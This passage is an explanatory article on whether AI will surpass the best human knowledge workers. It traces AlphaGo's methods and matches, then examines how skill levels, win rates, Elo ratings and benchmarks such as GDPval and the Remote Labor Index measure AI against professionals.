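# Will AI soon exceed the best human practitioners at knowledge work?

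## What happened when AlphaGo beat the best Go players, and what is now claimed for knowledge work?

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information or judgement, such as a report, a diagnosis, a legal memo, a proof or a program. AI systems now do some of this work, and some researchers, executives and commentators say they will soon do it better than the best people in each field. Many of them compare the present with March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many experts had expected such a win to take another ten years. The comparison's implications for knowledge work depend on what AlphaGo did and how it became able to do it.

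### Why Go seemed to need intuition

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A program that plays by looking ahead faces roughly b^d possible sequences of moves, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the number of moves in a game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes about 10^123 possible sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

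Go programs were still weak when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The size of Go's game tree does not fully explain this, because no computer can search the chess tree to the end either. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and estimate who is winning from the pieces' values and positions. IEEE Spectrum, in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, described this method and its success in checkers and Othello, but said that "Go is another matter entirely." All Go stones have the same value. As SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, explains in a retrospective on the match, the lead depends on which groups of stones will survive and which will connect, and programs could not reliably tell whether they were winning.

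Strong Go players relied on a kind of judgement that people called intuition. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and rested more on judgement. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told ITPro for *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* that people saw Go as "a final frontier due to its reliance on judgement and 'feel'".

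Go programs improved before AlphaGo. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many quick random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs, but beat top professionals only with a head start of four stones. In 2014 Coulom told a reporter that he didn't like to make predictions, but guessed that a machine would win without a head start in perhaps ten years; it took about a year and a half.

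### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind kept the tree search but guided it with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes by hand.

Silver's team first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players. The network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games played on an internet server, and training adjusted it to make the human's move more probable. On positions the team had held back from training, it picked the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4 per cent.

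The team then improved a copy of the imitator by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that strengthens whatever earns a higher reward. The copy played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, earning +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of a game. Training made the moves it had played in won games more probable and those in lost games less probable. The trained copy beat the imitator in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

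Earlier Go programs most lacked a way to estimate who was ahead, and AlphaGo's value network provided one. Silver and colleagues first trained the network on positions from complete human games, together with each game's winner, but it memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one outcome, so the network could learn very little from them beyond that outcome. The team therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

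The tree search joined these parts. In each simulated continuation AlphaGo followed, at every step, the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of visits so far. P led AlphaGo to look early at moves a strong human would probably play. The bonus u shrinks as visits add up, so Q comes to matter more than P. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the outcome of one fast game played from there to the end. When its thinking time ran out, it played the move with the most visits.

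The network trained to imitate human players worked better inside this search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver's team presumed this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. So the program that beat champions in 2015 and 2016 still used a model of human play to choose which moves to explore.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

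AlphaGo first played a professional in London on 5–9 October 2015. Fan Hui, the European champion of the previous three years, lost all five formal games but won two of five faster, unofficial games. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, when it published the method in *Nature*. The paper described the win as a feat that people had thought was "at least a decade away".

Fan was ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that runs to 9. Lee Sedol, a 9 dan with 18 international titles, was a much stronger player. After looking through Fan's games against the program, Lee thought it played like a top amateur and predicted that he would beat it by a wide margin. But he was judging the October version, and DeepMind had five more months to train the program.

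The match ran from 9 to 15 March in a Seoul hotel. Lee resigned the first game. In the second, at move 37 (counting both players' moves), AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line in a thinly occupied part of the board. One commentator called the move very strange, another took it for a mistake, and Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply. The policy network estimated that about one human player in ten thousand would have chosen it, so P was tiny in the search, but Q grew large enough to outweigh it. Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that around a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

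Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, he thought for half an hour before playing an unlikely move of his own, move 78, between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. The policy network had also given this move a probability of one in ten thousand. The search spends little time on moves rated so improbable, so it had hardly explored this one, and AlphaGo replied with a clear mistake. Its value network still put its chance of winning at around 70 per cent at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned that game and won the fifth.

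DeepMind kept improving the program. A version called Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals around the New Year of 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none.

AlphaGo Zero, introduced in October 2017, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe giving it the rules and a single network that produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The system played against itself, and in each position a tree search guided by the network found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. They trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the result of the game. The improved network then made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

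AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned by playing itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken months to train. After about three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training.

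| Date | Version | Opponent | Score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 3,739 |
| December 2016 – January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 4,858 |
| October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | not given |
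| October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 5,185 |

The ratings come from a tournament that DeepMind ran among programs for the AlphaGo Zero paper. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning. The version that Lee faced was rated 595 points above the one that Fan Hui faced, enough to win about 97 games in 100 against it, so Lee had prepared for a much weaker opponent than the one he played.

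### What people have in mind when they speak of an "AlphaGo moment"

The phrase refers first to the kind of skill involved. People seemed to read Go positions by feel, in a way they could not write down as rules. AlphaGo learned a working substitute for that intuition from examples and practice, without anyone having to explain it first.

People were also struck by how fast AlphaGo improved. From 2006 to 2015, Go programs had stayed at amateur level. AlphaGo then beat a 2-dan professional in October 2015, Lee five months later, and Ke Jie fourteen months after that. The gap in skill between a minor professional and the world's number one looks enormous to a player, but it was narrow for a system improving at this rate. The public had even less time to adjust, because DeepMind didn't announce the October match until six weeks before the games in Seoul.

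AlphaGo's success surprised experts, some more than others. Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled in an anniversary podcast quoted by ITPro that "nobody was expecting it to be solved any time soon". Yet Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had guessed in 2007 that it would take about ten years, and he was nearly right. Coulom gave a similar figure in 2014, shortly before AlphaGo won. Part of the surprise arose because the predicted date kept moving later.

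Finally, a contest settled the matter. Both sides had agreed on the rules and time limits, and nobody could dispute the score. Hassabis puts the audience at over 200 million. Lee's win in the fourth game left a little doubt about whether the best humans could still compete, and Master's 60 straight wins removed it.

### The claim about knowledge work

People almost immediately applied the lesson of AlphaGo's win to knowledge work. On 21 March 2016, six days after the last game in Seoul, Fortune (2016) predicted that an art expert's ability to sense a forgery and a doctor's ability to diagnose at a glance were "exactly the sorts of human advantages that will disappear first", and that machines would soon master planning supply chains and allocating marketing budgets. Writers have therefore been predicting for ten years that AI will soon repeat its success at Go in knowledge work.

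AlphaGo could only play Go, but the systems they have in mind today are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such a model can also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps and using tools such as search, files and code. Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero.

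Paul Roetzer, who founded and runs SmarterX and the Marketing AI Institute, two firms that teach businesses about AI, speaks of a "Move 37 moment" for knowledge workers. He defines it in SmarterX's *The World's Smartest People Acknowledge AI Can Do What They Do* as "the moment when you realize AI is better than you at what you do". The abstract of one of his talks, from the Marketing AI Institute, states that what Lee went through "is coming for every knowledge worker, in every industry".

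Roetzer's use of the term is looser than the original one in Go. Move 37 was evidence of originality because hardly any human would have chosen it and it turned out to be good. Hassabis uses the term in that sense when he writes that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Roetzer's definition concerns a person's state of mind. People can have the realisation when a system is merely faster or cheaper than they are, and they can be mistaken about it. Even in Go, the evidence that AlphaGo was the better player was the match score, which one remarkable move could not have replaced.

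Some people who report such a moment have strong credentials. Aditya Agarwal, a former chief technology officer of Dropbox, wrote after a weekend of programming with Claude that "something I was very good at is now free and abundant". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he felt "a little useless" when his company's coding tool suggested better features for an app than his own ideas. Lee Sedol now calls AlphaGo "a definitive preview of the AI era", in a statement that Hassabis published with his anniversary essay. When the two met again in Seoul in April 2026, Lee also warned people against letting AI take the lead in their thinking.

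These statements contain three separate claims, and evidence for one may do little to support another. The most modest is that AI systems already match experts. The astronomer David Kipping described a meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton where the lead faculty member said that AI models could do about 90 per cent of what he could do, and those present agreed that AI had reached "complete coding supremacy" over people. This is weak evidence, because it consists of impressions that SmarterX reports at third hand. The remaining 10 per cent may also be what distinguishes a leading scientist. In *I Think AGI Just Happened* (2026), the writer Daniel Miessler argues that a system able to "replace an average knowledge worker" arrived that July, in the form of an Anthropic product called Claude Tag. This is a lower bar, since an average worker is less skilled than an expert and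 further still from the best in a field.

Another claim is that AI will soon surpass the best human practitioners. Roetzer's abstract puts AI on a near-term path past the average human at most cognitive tasks, and cites researchers who expect it to be better than the best humans at all of them by the end of the decade. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who traces the "first rumblings" of the present upheaval to AlphaGo, goes further about mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, posted on 15 September 2026, he writes that he does not expect to "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it", though he adds that the change is "wildly unevenly distributed". Hassabis thinks AI has yet to show true invention, which in his view would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than finding a new strategy within an existing game, as AlphaGo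 did.

The last claim, that the change will be sudden, rests mostly on the analogy with Go. *The Agents Are Waking Up*, an essay from a newsletter on history and generative AI, reports a consensus in the AI community that "we've crossed an important threshold", and says that most outsiders who have heard this probably dismiss it as hype. A threshold that only insiders see is unlike AlphaGo's win in March 2016, when everyone could read the same score. The other two claims also don't imply a sudden change. Go programs stayed near the level of strong amateurs for years before they jumped, and AI systems could likewise match ordinary specialists for a long time, or overtake the best ones gradually, one task after another.

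## What would show that a system exceeds the best human practitioners?

Most knowledge work lacks the player rankings and clear winners that Go has. Nobody keeps a rating list of auditors or policy analysts, and somebody has to read and compare two memos on the same question to judge which is better. Before anyone can claim that AI has passed the best people in such a field, they need to settle who those people are and how to tell whose work is better.

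### Levels of human skill

Developers often report that a model has beaten "human performance", but the humans may be anyone from online crowd workers to a mathematics champion. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts published human scores into groups to place people on an index of AI capability. The scores in this table come from its data.

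| Level | Who belongs to it | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Crowd workers and others without special training | 35% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists or professionals in the field | 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond |
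| Committee of experts | Several experts whose answers the researchers combine | 35% on FrontierMath, a set of research-grade problems |
| Top performer | One of the best in the field, such as a Fields medallist | 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems |

The labels "expert", "top performer" and "committee" are used loosely. The two expert scores on GPQA Diamond come from different groups of specialists, and a model that scored 75 per cent would be above one group and below the other. The top performer on MATH was one person, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab also counts the top 5 per cent of test takers as top performers, which is a far lower standard than a Fields medal. A committee score is usually a majority vote or an average, but the FrontierMath score counts every problem solved by at least one of several teams,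 with about 40 people in total.

Typical and best results can differ widely even on tasks that need no training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI and people, reports that people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, yet essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on an earlier version of these puzzles, separates average performance, which changes with pay and time pressure, from competence, meaning whether any human can solve the problem.

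### The "Levels of AGI" scheme

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to define levels of skill by percentile in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They wanted to measure progress towards AGI in steps rather than argue about a single threshold.

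| Level | Minimum performance | Systems they placed there for a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
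| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill, so the comparison group for a test of English writing would exclude people who aren't fluent in English. Even this rule is hard to follow. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but by their own definition they should have compared it with people who can draw.

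The 99th percentile is also some way short of the best, since ten thousand people in a profession of a million are above it. Exceeding the best practitioners of a field means reaching Level 5 in that field. The table places even AlphaGo at Level 4, though Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate.

For a general system, the thresholds apply to most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as most, and they propose no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for assigning a system to a level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme's division of systems into narrow and general, and propose five degrees of breadth instead. The two-way division is a problem for knowledge work because AI systems beat experts on some tasks and fail on others that people find easy, an unevenness often called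 the jagged frontier. One system could be at Level 5 for part of a lawyer's job and at Level 2 for the rest.

Other definitions compare AI with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "superintelligence" only for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. The best individual practitioner falls between these standards, so a system could meet the first definition and still be much worse than the best lawyer, or surpass the best lawyer without meeting the second.

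### Win rates and Elo ratings

Where a field has no objective measure of performance, researchers can ask experts to compare two pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled files, one from the model and one from a human professional, and ranks them, which gives the model a win, tie or loss.

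The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins, but some reports add the ties. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40. Its win rate is 40 per cent without ties, 60 per cent with them, and 50 per cent if each tie counts as half a win. A headline could truthfully state that the model matched or beat professionals in 60 per cent of cases, even though the professionals also matched or beat the model in 60 per cent. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts ties as wins.

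Elo ratings, which also appeared in the history of AlphaGo, turn many comparisons into one number for each competitor. If A is rated d points above B, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that the model scored nearly 150 points higher than GPT-5.2. Under the standard Elo formula, a 150-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.375)), or about 70 per cent.

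Claude Opus 5.5 leads the table in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, which is good evidence that it beats other AI systems on the benchmark's tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company now compares models' submissions with one another, uses three AI models as judges and counts ties as half-wins. It fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. Without a human competitor on the same scale, nobody can convert Claude's score into a win rate against a professional.

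### Why beating typical experts is weak evidence of beating the best

A simple model shows how far apart the two achievements can be. In the model, experts' skill follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quality of each piece of work equals the worker's skill plus a random amount, also with standard deviation 1, because nobody works equally well every day. The AI has a fixed skill, a, and the quality of its work varies with the same standard deviation.

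When the AI faces a randomly drawn expert, the result depends on which expert it meets, how well that expert does and how well the AI does. Each contributes a variance of 1, for a total of 3. The AI therefore wins with probability Φ(a/√3), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. For a win rate of 70 per cent, a/√3 must be 0.52, so a is 0.91.

An expert at the 99th percentile has skill 2.33. With the opponent fixed, only the two day-to-day variations remain, and their variance is 2. The AI's chance of winning is Φ((0.91 − 2.33)/√2), or Φ(−1.00), which is about 16 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows here:

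| Win rate against a random expert | AI's skill | AI's percentile among experts | Win rate against an expert at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50th | 5% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 82nd | 16% |
| 80% | 1.46 | 93rd | 27% |
| 90% | 2.22 | 98.7th | 47% |
| 95% | 2.85 | 99.8th | 64% |

An AI that is as good as typical experts would beat the stronger expert only 5 per cent of the time. To match the stronger expert, it would have to beat typical experts about 91 per cent of the time.

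These figures depend on how consistent people's work is. If quality varied by only half a standard deviation from one piece of work to the next, an AI with the same 70 per cent win rate would beat the 99th-percentile expert about 1 per cent of the time. If it varied by two standard deviations, the AI would win about 40 per cent of the time. Luck would then play a large part in any single comparison, and many comparisons would be needed to show that the expert was better.

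Researchers can avoid this extrapolation by testing the best people directly, though there are few of them and their time is expensive. TasteVal, a test of research judgement, instead collects several experts' attempts and uses the best one as the standard. That standard is higher than a typical expert's work, but the best attempt may reflect luck as well as skill.

### How the test conditions change the result

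Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on how much time they have. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours for each task, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents may do better on long tasks, but a two-hour test would still not measure any advantage that people gain later.

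People normally work with tools and colleagues, but a test may not allow them to. In a study that Margondai and colleagues describe, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting anyone. A real patient with a baffling illness would probably see a specialist. Morris and colleagues suggest that whether people should have AI tools in such tests depends on the task. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver assistance, for example, because that is the realistic alternative.

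The number of attempts also affects the win rate. In an experiment for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four submissions and another copy of GPT-5 pick the best. In the worked example, an AI that could always submit the best of four attempts would raise its win rate against the 99th-percentile expert from 16 to about 37 per cent without becoming more skilled. If the expert also had four attempts, the AI's win rate would fall to about 8 per cent, because luck would decide fewer of the contests and the expert is more skilled.

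Developers can also get better results by paying for a model to reason for longer. Artificial Analysis rates Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,838 points at its maximum effort setting and 1,742 at a lower one, which implies that the model would win 63 per cent of comparisons against itself at the lower setting. A win at high cost still shows that the system has the skill, but readers need to know the cost to judge whether anyone could use the system routinely.

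Disagreement among graders also adds uncertainty. In GDPval, human experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If we ignore ties and suppose that one piece of work really is better, that rate implies each grader picks the better work about 82 per cent of the time. A model whose work was better in 90 per cent of comparisons would then win only 76 per cent of the verdicts. Random disagreement pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent, so the weaker side, whether AI or human, looks closer to the stronger one than it is.

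Blinding is also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so graders may have guessed who wrote what. AI judges are cheaper, and *Joules-to-GDP* reports that one agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72 per cent). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55 to 84 per cent.

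Work is harder to grade when it is better than the grader could produce. A panel of experts asked to grade AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played might have marked it down, because its value became clear only later in the game. Ordinary experts may likewise miss what makes a top performer's analysis better, or prefer a polished document with a flaw they can't see. When later events can show who was right, as with a forecast, they are better evidence than expert opinion.

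Finally, the test may have been in the model's training data. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of this from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Given only a bug's description, models found the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's projects than in other projects. Testing models on new problems avoids this. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved an officially certified gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on unseen problems and within the contestants' time limit. The comparison was unusually fair, but it was with school pupils rather than leading mathematicians.

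### Weaknesses in published human baselines

A human baseline is the score a described group of people got on the same tasks under stated conditions. Wei and colleagues examined the baselines used in AI evaluations in a paper for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough for robust comparisons between people and AI, and they proposed a checklist for improving them. The lab had the same problem with its own groups, most of which had only two to four scores. Some scores came from thousands of crowd workers and others from a handful of experts, with different time limits, incentives and tools.

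The human scores on *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language-understanding tasks, came from crowd workers and are a poor guide to what the best readers could do. The benchmark's creators trained workers on up to 30 examples, kept those who did at least as well as the median worker, and took the majority answer of five of them. Leading AI systems later beat the human scores on six of ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that on almost all the tasks, the people and the systems had answered different sets of questions. Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and low pay may have lowered some of the human scores. On a task where the pay is unknown, people got 18 per cent of yes-or-no answers wrong.

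### A checklist for a convincing comparison

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for the number of people in a baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. A claim to exceed the best practitioners needs these details and several more:

- The human side includes people whom their own field regards as among its best, and enough of them that one bad day can't decide the result.
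- Both sides do the same tasks, which are new to them and cover the main parts of the job.
- People have their usual tools, enough time and a good reason to do well.
- The report gives the number of attempts and the cost for each side.
- Graders don't know who produced the work and are skilled enough to judge it, or else a proof, a test or later events settle the matter.
- The results list wins, ties and losses separately, with the margin of error and the rate at which graders agreed.
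- Someone other than the system's developer runs or checks the comparison.
- The AI wins more often than it loses against the top performers themselves.

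## Do AI systems produce work as good as experienced professionals do?

When experts compare unlabelled work on self-contained office tasks, they now prefer the AI's version or call a tie about three-quarters of the time. On complete projects, the best systems still fail more often than they succeed, with newest scores of about 16 per cent on a set of freelance commissions and 46 per cent on a set of technical workflows. These results are compatible because the tests cover different work and use different standards.

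### How GDPval works

OpenAI's GDPval covers office work across much of the American economy. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work was digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, software developers, film editors and concierges, and the people in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. The benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total.

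Professionals based the tasks on work they had done in their jobs. They had at least four years' experience and averaged 14, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Massachusetts General Hospital. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten, after an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average.

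The paper gives the average working time as seven hours, but its summary tables give 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the 220 public tasks. A few very long tasks raise these averages, and half the tasks in the full set take four hours or less.

OpenAI used the 220 public tasks for blind grading. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts from the occupation compared each attempt with the human's work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

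### A sample task

The poster that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reproduces a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge team handles reservations for new and prospective members, who can stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The task is to make a PDF that sets out the standard procedure for entering a reservation. The task comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots of the booking software. The PDF has to include every step and system, look professionally branded, and work both in print and on a screen.

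To do this, an AI system has to read both files, match the screenshots to the steps and lay out a clear document. It doesn't have to learn how the club takes reservations, because somebody has already written that down. It can't ask the manager what goes wrong with the current procedure, as a good concierge might do first.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that some GDPval tasks may leave little room to improve on the human version, so they prefer to count ties along with wins. Other tasks need more searching and judgement. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

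### From 47.6 to 74 per cent

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, experts rated 47.6 per cent of the deliverables from the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5.2 reached 71 per cent that December. Patwardhan and colleagues still describe the best models as "approaching industry experts" in the abstract of their ICLR paper, but on their poster they report roughly 74 per cent for the top model.

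Brand and Burnham list wins and ties separately. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of comparisons, tied 14 per cent and lost 26 per cent. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50 per cent, tied 21 per cent and lost 29 per cent. The two versions differ by ten points in wins but only three in wins and ties together. Both won far more often than they lost, so on these tasks they did better than the professionals they were compared with.

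*LLM Benchmark Watch*, an aggregator, gives GPT-5.5 a higher score of 84.9 per cent, but doesn't state who did the grading or how it counts ties. It also dates the model's launch to August 2026, although researchers had already published tests of it in June. The 74 per cent figure is better supported, because the poster describes it as a comparison with industry experts. Although OpenAI ran that comparison on its own model, the same method ranked a competitor's model highest in the first round.

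Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders liked the look of Claude's slides and documents. GPT-5 followed instructions more closely, but more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares and 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt telling it to turn each page into an image and check it before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64 per cent and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the gap between AI and professionals in 2025 therefore came from broken layouts, which are much easier to fix than a lack of professional knowledge. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

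### How serious the failures are

Patwardhan's team asked other experts to review the comparisons in which GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's. In nearly half of them, the experts found GPT-5's work acceptable but the professional's stronger. They rated GPT-5's work too bad to use in about 26 per cent, and catastrophic in another 3 per cent or so, meaning that it was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23 per cent, unlike the original graders, they preferred GPT-5's version.

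GPT-5's win rate was 39 per cent, so it lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons. Up to about 18 per cent of all its deliverables were therefore unfit for use, and up to 2 per cent were catastrophic. In nursing or law, the harm from one catastrophic document in fifty could outweigh the benefit of many good ones. Newer models lose less often, but an employer would also need to know whether their rarer failures are just as dangerous, which a win rate doesn't measure.

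### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole jobs instead of single documents. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the material from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The 240 projects took people an average of 29 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

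The researchers left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, and anything that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web viewer. The remaining projects lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. They decide whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

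Evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed at first, and any two evaluators who reject almost everything will almost always agree. They spent an average of only 11 minutes on each evaluation. That is enough time to notice a corrupt file or an eight-second video where the brief asked for eight minutes, both of which occurred. It may be too little to judge work that is close to acceptable, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables grow more complex.

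Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of AI deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Agents did succeed at some projects involving audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

Scores have since climbed quickly. Less than eight months after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The difference hardly matters, because with 240 projects the margin of error runs from about 12 to 21 per cent.

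More time and better tools explain part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Newer agents get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticises each draft. The models have also improved. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

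Even Fable 5's better work can fall short of professional standards. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's design much better than earlier models' designs, but still unprofessional because its prongs were crude and rounded.

### Why AI judges and GDPval-AA can't settle the matter

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The team adjusted the judge until it passed about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models, as human graders had, and then applied it to two newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the shares that human graders passed, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

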